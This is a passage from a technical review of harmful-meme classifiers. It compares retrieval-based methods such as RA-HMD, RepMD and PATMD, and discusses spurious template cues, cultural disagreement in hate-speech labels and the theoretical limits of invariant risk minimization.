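| Logistic classifier | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Generated word | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Vote among neighbours | 69.3 | 81.7 |

This is the best evidence for retrieval. The logistic classifier and the vote use the same vectors, but only the vote uses labels from the new dataset. Some of its advantage probably comes from HarMeme's wider definition of harm, which those labels already reflect. An operator whose policy changes would benefit in the same way.

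The network never trained on the "unseen" datasets in these tests, but the bank holds the whole labelled training split of the new dataset. The next table compares the vote's accuracy with that of three alternatives. The first two systems were trained on HarMeme for the Hateful Memes test and on Hateful Memes for the other tests. Harm-P, a companion to HarMeme, covers US politics.

| New dataset | Labelled memes in the bank | Fine-tuned VLM with four examples in the prompt | RA-HMD, vote | GPT-4o with a prompt optimized for the dataset | RA-HMD trained on the new dataset |
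|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 8,500 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 62.4 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 88.1 |
| MAMI | 9,000 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| Harm-P | 3,020 | 56.4 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 91.6 |
| MultiOFF | 445 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 71.1 |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | 55.4 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

The vote beat the four-example prompt on every dataset, and adding more examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. But GPT-4o, a larger general model, did better than the vote on three of the six datasets. On MultiOFF, the vote's 63.8% is barely above the 61.1% from labeling every test meme offensive.

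The last column is the strongest evidence against the claim that a growing bank can replace retraining. When RA-HMD was trained on the same memes that had been in the bank, it did better on all six datasets, by 4 points on MAMI and 27 on Harm-P. By the paper's estimate, both stages of training take about four hours on one consumer graphics card and cost about a dollar, so an operator may as well retrain once thousands of new labels exist. A bank is most useful in the hours after a new kind of meme appears, when only a few labelled examples exist and retraining on them alone might cause overfitting.

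### Looking for invariance in how people design memes

Explicit knowledge might help a classifier learn more from a few examples. An explanation of one meme can apply to others that look nothing like it, provided that their makers used the same trick. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) bases RepMD on this idea. It looks for what stays the same in the way people construct harmful memes, since pictures, slang and targets all change.

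In one recurring design, called "human specification", the maker takes a general fact or fault and attaches it to one group of people. In one misogynous meme, the maker attributes bad parenting to "crazy" women. In a racist meme, red circles draw attention to Black people's nose studs. The two memes have no words or objects in common, but an explanation of the first can help a VLM interpret the second.

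RepMD builds its store of designs from past memes that VLMs misjudged:

1. **Fail-reason tree.** Five VLMs judge each past meme. If at least three get it wrong, a larger VLM receives their answers, explains why they failed and files the explanation under a type of harm and two levels of subtype. The system adds the common reasons to the detection prompt and tries again, so the tree comes to hold memes that better instructions alone don't solve.
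2. **Design concept graph.** The larger VLM then reconstructs how someone made each of these memes. It considers whether another element could have replaced the one in the meme, why the maker chose this one, and whether the replacement would also be harmful. If any parent could have illustrated the joke about bad parenting, the choice of a "crazy" woman is what makes it an attack. The graph records the maker's steps, the goal they serve, and whether the steps work together, as alternatives or by exclusion ("and", "or", "not"). Jiang and colleagues took this structure from attack trees, which security engineers use to map the ways of breaking into a system.
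3. **Pruning.** Many memes share a design, so the system removes redundant parts of the graph. It uses singular value decomposition, a way of approximating a large matrix with fewer components, and retains about three quarters of the nodes.
4. **Retrieval and guidance.** For a new meme, the system retrieves the related steps from the graph and converts them into text. The VLM turns that text into instructions for this particular meme, and then uses the instructions to judge it.

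The main test used GOAT-Bench, a collection of memes that the researchers sorted into racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity. RepMD raised the accuracy of the VLM Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro from 69.9% to 81.1% when its graph was built from past memes of the same type. GPT-4o did slightly better with RepMD, at 82.3%. When the graph was built only from the other four types, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 points across four VLMs. In the same test, RA-HMD fell from 72.2% to 51.8%.

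A small drop is partly to be expected because RepMD doesn't fine-tune the VLM on any one type of harm, so the ablations are more informative. When GPT-4o generated the design steps itself, accuracy across types fell from 80.0% to 70.9%, so the graph contributed information that the VLM did not already have. Accuracy was 77.1% when the system retrieved by image similarity instead, so retrieving by design similarity worked somewhat better.

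To test performance over time, Jiang and colleagues collected 500 Twitter memes from each quarter of 2025, using 400 to build the graph and 100 for testing. They compared a graph from the same quarter as the test memes with one from the quarter before. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Graph | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 50 | 55 | 65 |
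| GPT-4o | Same quarter | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | Previous quarter | 65 | 65 | 78 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro | None | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro | Same quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro | Previous quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |

The paper reports an average gain of 0.3 points from using the older graph. The individual differences are +5, −1, −2 and three zeros, a net gain of two correct answers out of 600, so the average is no evidence that older knowledge works better. The results are consistent with a graph that loses little value in three months, though 100 memes per quarter are too few to detect a modest decline. Using either graph rather than none has a much clearer benefit of 10 to 20 points.

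If last quarter's graph is as good as a fresh one, frequent updating is less urgent than supporters of retrieval suppose. RepMD would then support a form of invariance, but one found in the maker's method instead of in image or text features.

The comparison with RA-HMD in this test is hard to interpret. RA-HMD scored 45% to 55% with examples from the same quarter and 31% to 44% with examples from the previous one. Chance is about 50%, so the lowest scores may come from a mismatch between the system's training labels and the test labels, or from an error in how the researchers ran it.

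A smaller experiment shows that updating could matter most for coded symbols. Members of a Minecraft community used objects from the game, such as the exploding "Creeper" and a fire-lighting tool, to stand for real weapons. GPT-4o alone judged 31 of 50 such memes correctly. With a graph that included earlier examples of the same design, it judged 47 correctly. Someone who has never seen the code can't work it out from general principles, but can read it after seeing a few explained examples.

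### Learning from expected mistakes

PATMD, from a team that overlaps with RepMD's, stores reasons why a model might misjudge a meme. In *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each past meme at four levels: the broad topic, the subject, the technique (such as irony or a stereotype) and how the meme uses it. GPT-4o then explained what might cause a model to miss the harm in a harmful meme or raise a false alarm on a harmless one.

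Given a new meme, PATMD retrieves harmful and harmless memes with similar pictures or captions. It ranks them higher if their four-level descriptions also match, and adds the explanations from the top two to the VLM's prompt. In one example from the paper, two memes use "vegetable" as an insult to disabled people, but they look so different that ordinary matching gives them a similarity of only 0.55. Their matching descriptions raise the score to 0.95.

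The most relevant test used 500 political memes posted on X between April 1 and July 1, 2025. All the stored explanations came from older datasets. The VLM InternVL3-14B reached 67.0% accuracy on its own and 72.6% with PATMD, a gain of 28 memes. Labeling every meme harmless would have scored 60%. As with RepMD, older explanations helped with new memes, so the result is better evidence of how well explanations transfer than of the value of updating them.

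Two details make the gain harder to interpret. First, several VLMs drafted the labels for the 500 memes by majority vote, and human experts then checked and corrected them. If the experts tended to accept plausible drafts, the final labels may favor the answers that VLMs typically give. Second, it is unclear how much the retrieval itself contributed. On GOAT-Bench, PATMD raised InternVL3-14B's accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0%. When Wang and colleagues drew the candidates at random instead of by similarity, accuracy still rose to 69.6%, which is about 70% of the full gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from general warnings about irony and hidden insults, regardless of which memes they came from, and from a prompt that makes the model reason in steps.

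### Spurious cues in the bank

A bank built from biased data has the same biases as a classifier trained on that data, but the spurious cue operates through similarity. Suppose 90% of a bank's memes with a certain template are hateful, and the network places memes with that template close together. A new harmless meme with the template might have 20 neighbours that share it, 18 of them hateful. If all 20 have a similarity of 0.8, the vote gives a probability of hate above 99.9%.

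RGCL's hard negatives offer some protection. If the training data include harmless memes with the template, the loss pushes them away from the hateful ones, and the network has to learn some other feature that separates the two. But if every training meme with the template is hateful, no hard negative will contain the template. Counterfactual training data could supply the missing harmless examples.

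A bank is also easier to correct locally than a trained classifier. If moderators add ten harmless memes that use the template and have a similarity of 0.9 to the new meme, these additions replace half of its 20 neighbours. The probability of hate falls to 7%, even though nine of the ten remaining neighbours are hateful. Under ordinary training, ten memes among thousands would hardly affect the average error.

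But the same correction can cause new mistakes. If the template still signals hate in the community that supplied the original examples, the ten additions may make the classifier miss hateful memes there. In the RGCL paper, Mei and colleagues suggest separate banks for different cultural settings, which would solve this problem as long as the operator knows where each post comes from.

A bad entry in written knowledge can affect many memes at once. *MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that irrelevant or conflicting retrieved knowledge can mislead a model. Its system stores general rules about harm derived from groups of similar memes. To limit the influence of a bad rule, the VLM first interprets the meme without retrieved knowledge. It then receives rules for both harmful and harmless memes and weighs them against its initial interpretation.

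MemeLogos's rule selection could still preserve spurious cues. It keeps a harmless rule only if at least three memes support it, but keeps a harmful rule however few memes support it, so as not to lose rare forms of abuse. A rule based on a single hateful meme can easily include an accidental detail, such as the template, and the selection step would not remove it.

### The need for labels

Someone has to recognize a new kind of hateful meme before it can enter the bank with the right label. Until then, the classifier's vote relies on old examples. The banks in the RA-HMD tests held between 445 and 9,000 labelled memes, and RepMD used 400 per quarter, each labelled by three annotators. A large platform could realistically gather that many labelled memes over several months, but not on the first day of a new meme. Tests with ten or fifty new examples would better show how quickly a bank can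 correct a classifier.

ALARM, a system introduced in *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025), uses no human labels. A VLM judges unlabelled memes, and the system keeps the VLM's most confident judgments, which are mostly about explicit memes. ALARM then pairs each meme judged harmful with a similar one judged harmless. The VLM compares the memes in each pair to write guidance for itself, which it then applies to less obvious memes. The paper reports that ALARM outperforms competitive label-based methods and adapts well to newly emerging memes.

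This could shorten the delay for new topics and new pictures, where what the VLM has already learned about hate still applies. It is less promising for spurious cues and changes of meaning. A VLM that associates a logo with harmlessness may mislabel memes with that logo with high confidence, and would then learn from its own wrong labels. It also cannot give the right label to a symbol whose new meaning it has never encountered. In those cases, a person who knows the community still has to explain the meme.

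Written explanations may at least save some of that person's time. In a small trial by Jiang and colleagues, six people judged ten harmful memes with and without RepMD's guidance. The guidance saved them 15 to 30 seconds per meme, but this figure covers only the memes they analyzed successfully.

### Test memes that the model may have seen

The highest scores for RepMD and PATMD come from GOAT-Bench, which combines public datasets including Hateful Memes, MAMI, MultiOFF and HarMeme. These were online for years before companies trained the tested VLMs, so the pretraining data may include the memes and perhaps their labels. The VLMs' accuracy would then overstate how well they handle unfamiliar memes, and some of the accuracy attributed to retrieval would come from memorization.

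The 2025 memes are a better test, but the results are mixed. GPT-4o without retrieval scored 69.4% on GOAT-Bench and only 50% to 65% on the 2025 Twitter memes, as one would expect if its training data had included the older memes. But the newer memes may just be harder, and InternVL3-14B scored higher on the 2025 political memes (67.0%) than on GOAT-Bench (62.0%).

Comparing the same VLM with and without retrieval reduces the effect of memorization, because a memorized answer helps in both cases. PATMD added 11.0 points to InternVL3-14B's accuracy on GOAT-Bench and 5.6 points on the 2025 memes. InternVL3-14B came out in April 2025, so its training data can't have included most of the 2025 memes. About half of the gain therefore remained on memes that were new to both the model and the knowledge base.

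## When an image or template is part of the meaning

Invariance objectives, edited training data and retrieval can all weaken a spurious cue, but they can also weaken evidence of hate when applied to the wrong feature. A picture of a skunk is harmless with most captions, but it turns "Love the way you smell today" into an insult. A template can also change a meme's meaning once users share an understanding of what the picture stands for. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a set of 5,000 Arabic memes, includes a television still that people reuse for everyday sarcasm, and only the picture and text together make clear that the meme is harmless.

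### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Far more called correlations spurious because they fail on new data (126 papers), are irrelevant to the task (104), do harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons. Relevance is hard to apply as a separate test because it depends on how the task is defined. For example, a meme's picture is irrelevant to finding hateful wording but relevant to finding hateful memes.

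The other definitions can give conflicting results for a single template. Suppose a cartoon burglar conventionally means that whoever the caption names is a thief. On one forum, people mostly aim it at immigrants, with captions such as "My new neighbors are from [country]", and 90 of 100 burglar memes are hateful. In a second community, most members are immigrants who use the burglar to joke about their cats, and only 20 of 100 burglar memes are hateful.

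| Meaning of "spurious" | Test | Is the burglar spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| Not causal | Replace the picture and see whether the correct label changes | No. Over a picture of a welcome mat, the caption about the neighbors is harmless. |
| Not stable | Compare how often the template accompanies hate in each community | Yes. The share is 90% in one and 20% in the other. |
| Not acceptable to use | See who suffers from the errors | Yes, if the classifier uses it alone. It would wrongly flag 80 of the immigrants' 100 memes. |
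| Not what a human would rely on | Ask how a person reads the meme | No for a moderator who knows the convention, yes for one who doesn't. |

The conflict between the first two rows depends partly on whether the feature is the burglar picture alone or the picture combined with a nationality. The picture alone has an unstable link to hate, but the combination may be hateful in both communities. IRM looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every environment, so it could in principle keep the combination and stop using the picture alone. A method that erases the picture from the network's vectors loses the combination as well.

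A cue can also be stable but unacceptable to use. Bell and Wang point out that minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so the link between naming them and toxicity is stable. A classifier that uses this link still penalizes harmless posts about those groups. An invariance penalty will not remove the link if it is equally strong in every training source, even if the result is unfair.

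Neither stability nor human judgment is a neutral standard. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, as Bell and Wang note, so researchers have to decide which communities and periods a classifier must handle. They also have to decide whose judgment it should match.

### Predicting a label and affecting it

How often a feature accompanies hate doesn't determine whether it is part of the meaning. Eisenstein (2022) shows why in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using invented restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" would not make a favorable review unfavorable. If "is" and "isn't" are equally common in good and bad reviews, neither word predicts the label, but swapping one for the other reverses a review's judgment.

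The four skunk and tumbleweed memes are an example of the second kind. Neither picture predicts the label on its own, but exchanging the pictures changes every label. MAMI's bias scores have the opposite limitation. The high score for "dishwasher" shows that the word predicts misogyny in that dataset, but not whether a particular insult depends on it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

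Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures that make the difference more precise. Applied to memes, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** among hateful memes with the feature, how often the correct label would change if someone replaced it.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among harmless memes without the feature, how often adding it would make the meme hateful.

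Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a sufficiency below 1 spurious to some degree, but a classifier should not ignore all such features. It should ignore the website name "motifake", which has low necessity and sufficiency. The burglar also has low sufficiency, because adding it to a cat joke doesn't make the joke harmful, but its necessity is high in the memes about neighbors, so a classifier should use it together with the caption.

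Their experiments used only text, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared an irrelevant cue, a "!!" they added to some sentences, with a necessary one, the number of words the two sentences share. Removing the word-overlap information from a language model's internal vectors sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples, while removing the "!!" information made little difference. Balancing the training data also worked differently for the two cues. Models trained only on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it, and vice versa, but models trained on sentences with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap.

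A template that people use in both harmless and hateful memes therefore needs two kinds of test, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls invariance tests and sensitivity tests. In an invariance test, replacing the picture of the burglar in a cat joke should leave the prediction unchanged. In a sensitivity test, replacing it in the meme about neighbors should change the prediction from hateful to harmless. A classifier that ignores the picture passes the invariance test but fails the sensitivity test.

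### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the first kind of test into a formal requirement. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the post as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

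f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Unlike IRM, which compares environments, this requirement compares two versions of the same post, and training for it needs only one environment. Researchers rarely have both versions, so Veitch and colleagues derived statistical patterns that an invariant classifier must produce. They penalized departures from those patterns using the MMD distance, which alignment methods also use.

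The right penalty depends on whether the post causes the label or the label causes the post. If the label causes the post, because an author set out to express hate and chose words and pictures to do so, the classifier's scores should have the same distribution with and without the cue *within each class*. If the post causes the label, because annotators judge it after reading it, and some outside factor links the cue to the label, the scores should have the same distribution *overall*. Meme datasets could fit either description, depending on whether "hateful" refers to the author's intent or the annotators' reading.

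The choice of requirement matters a great deal when the cue and hate often occur together. Suppose 90 of 100 memes with the burglar are hateful, but only 10 of 100 without it. A perfect classifier meets the within-class requirement but fails the overall one, because it flags 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. To flag the same share of both groups, a classifier would have to misclassify at least 80 of the 200 memes. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when the legitimate evidence in a post is also correlated with the cue.

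The tests of these penalties used text, mainly Amazon product reviews. Models trained with the right penalty were less sensitive to swapped adjectives and more accurate when the spurious correlation changed, but somewhat less accurate in-domain. With the wrong penalty, one group of models became more sensitive to the swaps than models with no penalty.

Even the right penalty is appropriate only if the classifier can do without the cue. Veitch and colleagues call a link "purely spurious" if the part of the post that the cue doesn't influence would be enough to estimate the label once the accidental association was removed. The burglar image doesn't meet this condition, because the caption about the neighbors is not enough on its own. An invariant classifier would therefore discard information that helps in every community. Whether to accept that loss can't be decided mathematically, and Veitch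 and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst.

### What happens when a classifier can't see the group

A group's name is a harder case than a template. Classifiers often unfairly treat the name as a sign of hate, but a moderator usually has to know whom a meme targets to judge whether it is hateful. The table uses invented memes to compare a classifier that has learned to flag a group's name with one that never sees the name.

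| Meme | Correct label | Classifier that flags the name | Classifier without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday greeting to an immigrant group | Harmless | False alarm | Correct |
| Burglar, "My new neighbors are from [country]" | Hateful | Correct | Miss, because no target is visible |
| Explicit dehumanizing insult to the group | Hateful | Correct | Correct, because the insult remains |
| Burglar, joke about a cat | Harmless | Correct | Correct |

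Removing a picture of the target, such as the elderly woman in MemeCF's "you can hide but you can't run" meme, can do the same damage.

The best measurements of this trade-off come from text. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They compared ordinary training with deleting 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "black", from all posts. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain these words, and assumed the articles were free of hate. The figures are averages over ten runs.

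| Training on Gab posts | Precision | Recall on hateful posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Group words removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on group words, weak | 70.2 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Penalty on group words, strong | 64.3 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

Removing the words cut the number of wrongly flagged articles from about 2,780 to 1,280, but the classifier also missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful test posts. The increase in misses is uncertain, since recall varied by about seven points between runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, recall rose from 54.4% to 57.0% with the words removed.

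The penalty in the last two rows is a better solution than removal because it leaves the words in the input. Kennedy and colleagues estimated the importance of a group word by masking it in many contexts and averaging the effect on the hate score, then added the square of this importance to the training loss. A word that raises the score in every context incurs a large penalty, but the classifier can still use it in combination with particular neighboring words. With the strong penalty, false alarms on the news articles fell as much as they did after removal, without the loss of recall. However, precision on Gab dropped by more than five points, which means a larger share of the posts flagged there were false alarms.

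Replacing every group name with the same placeholder avoids some of the damage, because it still shows that the post mentions a group, but it hides which one. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not. With a placeholder, both become the same sentence, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They suggest requiring equal scores only for versions of harmless comments, since swapping the group in a harmless comment will usually produce another harmless one. For memes, this would protect holiday greetings without forcing a classifier to treat every version of an attack alike.

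A classifier trained on posts with swapped group names can react less to the names and still miss more of the abuse aimed at one group than at another, perhaps because people attack different groups in different ways. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) added copies of Civil Comments posts to the training data, each with a different group's name and the original label. For race, the average change in BERT's score after a swap fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap between the miss rates for comments about Black people and about white people widened from 10.0 to 18.5 points. The corresponding gaps for gender and religion narrowed.

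### The same meme in five countries

All the examples so far assume each post has a single correct label. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, tested that assumption by asking people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to label the same 300 memes. They selected 45 templates on 15 topics, such as Islam, feminism and law enforcement, from a website where users add captions to pictures. They kept only captions that depended on the picture and contained no wordplay. They used Google Translate to translate the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and two native speakers of each language checked and corrected the translations. At least five annotators from each country labeled every meme in their own language, using the same United Nations definition of hate speech, and the majority vote became that country's label.

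American annotators labeled 51% of the memes as hate speech, and Chinese annotators labeled 63%. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, with 78% agreement between the United States and Germany and 67% between the United States and India. All five countries agreed on 44%. Agreement was highest for religion (78%) and lowest for the LGBTQ+ category (61%), where the United States and China agreed on 42%.

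Some of this disagreement would occur without any cultural difference, because annotators within a country also disagree. To estimate how much, Bui and colleagues repeatedly divided randomly chosen annotations from all five countries into two groups, which agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged only five points lower, while agreement between the United States and India was twelve points lower. Comparing two groups from the same country would be a cleaner test, because the random groups mix nationalities.

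Seven people with ties to both India and the United States explained why labels from the two countries differed. About 85% of their reasons concerned culture, including sensitivity about minorities, social norms, political history and stereotypes that exist in only one country. Translation errors accounted for 5%.

One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators considered it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported about 1,200 crimes, nearly half of them sexual offenses, which led to a bitter dispute over refugees. Someone who doesn't know this may see only a joke about a party. All the annotators saw the same picture and words, so no feature of the post can explain why their labels differ.

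### The context a classifier would need

Disagreement between countries limits how accurate a classifier can be if it sees only the post. A classifier that matched every American label in Multi3Hate would match only 67% of the Indian ones, and no such classifier could average more than 83.5% across the two countries. Across all five countries, choosing the majority label for each meme would give an average of about 84%. These limits partly reflect ordinary disagreement among annotators, so better labels might raise them somewhat, but invariance training can't. It could keep only the features on which the communities agree, and would discard whatever makes the Cologne meme hateful in Germany.

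The classifier needs a further input, c, so that it estimates P(y | x, c) instead of P(y | x). For the Cologne meme, c would have to include the country and the events of 2015. For a symbol such as Pepe the Frog, it would include the forum and the date. For an insult that group members use among themselves, it would include who is speaking to whom.

Naming a country in the prompt is not enough to make a model judge memes as people there do. GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels for the English memes but only 63.1% of the Indian ones. When Bui and colleagues named the country in the prompt, its agreement with each country's labels fell by between one and four points. Local examples may be more useful. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models one example per label, chosen by native speakers, and found that weaker models improved most. They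 also describe an Arabic meme in which someone complains to a partner, literally, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers understand this as exaggerated frustration, but the English version resembles an attack on women. The context given to a model must therefore include how the community uses a phrase, as well as its literal meaning.

Context can also become a spurious cue. If most training posts from one forum are hateful, a classifier that takes the forum as input may flag everything from it. Parallel labels like those in Multi3Hate could reveal this kind of error, because every meme has labels from every country in the dataset. The prediction should change with the country only where annotators from different countries disagree. When people from several communities see the same post, the operator still has to decide whose reading counts, or hide the post only in some places.

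## What differences between training sources invariance methods need

Invariance objectives work only if a spurious cue's link to the label varies between training environments while a good feature's link stays the same. Data from real platforms can violate either condition.

### How IRM can keep a template and discard the content

In the hypothetical example used to explain IRM, a template agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. If it instead agreed 85% of the time in both, its log-odds would be 1.73 in each. A classifier could then use the template without being overconfident or underconfident in either environment, and the IRMv1 penalty would be zero. IRM would follow the template just as ERM does, however large the penalty weight λ.

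A small difference between environments doesn't help much. If the template agrees with the label 84% of the time in one environment and 86% in the other, the penalty falls from 0.015 to 0.0006. IRM would then need a λ above 450 to select the content feature, by the same comparison that earlier gave roughly 20. Chance can also produce a gap this large. With 1,000 memes per environment, two samples from the same community would typically differ by about 1.6 points.

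Strict invariance can also discard a good feature if its agreement with the label varies between sources. Suppose the content feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in one community and 60% in another, perhaps because people in the second use more irony. Its log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41. A classifier trained on both communities learns log-odds of 0.73, which is too low for the first and too high for the second, so the penalty is above zero. The penalty falls to zero only if the classifier ignores the feature. If the template agrees with the label 85% of the time in both communities, strict invariance keeps the template and discards the content, which is the opposite of what an operator wants.

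The same failure can occur when hate is more common in one training source than in another. In the opening example, the share of the meaning rule's flags that were correct fell from 80% to 17% when hate became rarer. IRM trained on both communities would therefore penalize the rule.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures in general terms, noting that IRM turns into ERM when the environments are identical and fails if the link between a cause and the label varies between them. Weighting the data so that each environment has the same share of hateful posts corrects for differences in prevalence, but the operator then has to readjust the classifier's probabilities for the real rate on each platform. Reweighting by class cannot correct for a content feature that is less reliable in one environment.

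### How many environments are enough

Two environments are enough for one template, but a platform has many cues, and a classifier can combine them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this case mathematically. Its model assumes that the share of each class is the same in every environment, that each environment supplies unlimited data, and that every feature follows a bell curve whose center depends on the label. The center also depends on the environment for "environmental" features, which represent spurious cues.

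In a small example of this kind, a classifier gives each meme a score for its template and another for its caption formula. The table shows the average scores of hateful memes. Harmless memes have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the spread of scores is the same everywhere.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Caption formula score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
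| Sum of the two | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each cue's link to hate differs between platforms A and B, but the sum of the two cue scores has exactly the same link on both. A classifier trained on these two platforms can therefore use the sum without penalty, and it will fail on a platform where both cues' links are reversed. The sum's link is different on platform C, so adding C to the training data rules out the sum, and no other weighting of the two scores has the same link on all three platforms.

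Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier if there are more environments than environmental features. With as many or fewer, IRM's optimal solution relies on spurious features, because a combination like the sum above satisfies the constraint and lowers the training loss. Kumari and colleagues' list for MAMI alone has 50 terms. If the links of all 50 varied independently, the theorem would require at least 51 environments.

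For non-linear networks, the result is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the spurious features on nearly all inputs that resemble the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, so it looks invariant in training. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM, and if the spurious links reverse there, it is wrong on almost every example. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. Still, meme classifiers constantly receive unfamiliar images, and a low penalty on the training data does not guarantee that they will ignore spurious features in those images.

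*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports a more hopeful result for the exact version of IRM. If inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly (in the mathematical sense of "analytic"), almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariance. If the variation is only continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range can miss a change elsewhere. Online communities may not vary smoothly in this sense, since the meaning of a symbol can change abruptly.

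Enforcing exact invariance can also select the wrong feature when several have stable links to the label. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features have such links, but one is absent more often in some environments. If that feature is common in training, IRM selects it, and the classifier does worse where the feature is rare. A classifier that relied on a coded phrase that reliably signals hate would have this problem on a platform where few people use the phrase.

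### When the practical penalty is zero but the classifier is not invariant

In each environment, IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the scores by the same factor would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues found this test too weak, because errors on different kinds of examples can cancel out.

In a meme version of their example, a content feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments. A template agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other, so the content feature is both more stable and more predictive. Scores run from −1 for certainly harmless to 1 for certainly hateful, and the loss is half the squared error. The first two numeric columns show how strongly each method favors the label that the content indicates.

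| Method | Score when template agrees with content | Score when they conflict | Training losses | Loss when template is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with λ approaching infinity | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the template more than ERM does. In the first environment, the correct scores are 0.95 when the two features agree and 0.38 when they conflict. IRMv1 assigns 0.96, which is slightly too high, and 0.29, which is too low, and the two errors cancel exactly in the penalty. They also cancel in the second environment, where the correct scores are 0.93 and 0.50. Adding environments doesn't help as long as the template agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

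All three methods still choose the same label for every example, so only the scores are worse here. Worse scores matter to an operator who removes posts that score above a threshold. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits in these proportions. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM instead of worse, probably because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

Limited data can also make the penalty exclude good features. In a further example, the good feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments. Kamath and colleagues changed these rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and altered the other feature's rates by similarly small amounts, to imitate sampling error. The strict version of the penalty then excluded every useful feature, and the classifier gave every input a score of zero. A modest λ avoids this problem, but it also lets the classifier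 use a template whose link to the label varies by only two points between environments. Using a large λ without losing the good features requires more data per environment.

### Splitting the data without source labels

If a dataset doesn't record where its memes came from, an algorithm could try to find the environments itself. But different ways of splitting the same memes can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows two ways to divide 2,000 hypothetical memes into two environments of 1,000.

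| | All memes | Split 1, first half | Split 1, second half | Split 2, first half | Split 2, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and content both right | 1,275 | 675 | 600 | 680 | 595 |
| Only template right | 425 | 225 | 200 | 170 | 255 |
| Only content right | 225 | 75 | 150 | 120 | 105 |
| Neither right | 75 | 25 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Template agrees with label | 85% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
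| Content agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |

IRM penalizes reliance on the template with the first split and on the content with the second. Nothing in the memes or their labels shows which split to use. *ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) proves more generally that learning invariant features without environment labels is impossible unless there is additional information or a further assumption. The date of a post is one example of such information.

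Researchers sometimes supply the missing assumption by naming the cue. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov trained a separate model on the suspect feature alone. They sorted the training examples by whether this model predicted them correctly, then mixed the two groups in different proportions to make two environments. Researchers could do the same for memes by training a model on the template alone. But this gives up IRM's main attraction, that nobody has to list the cues.

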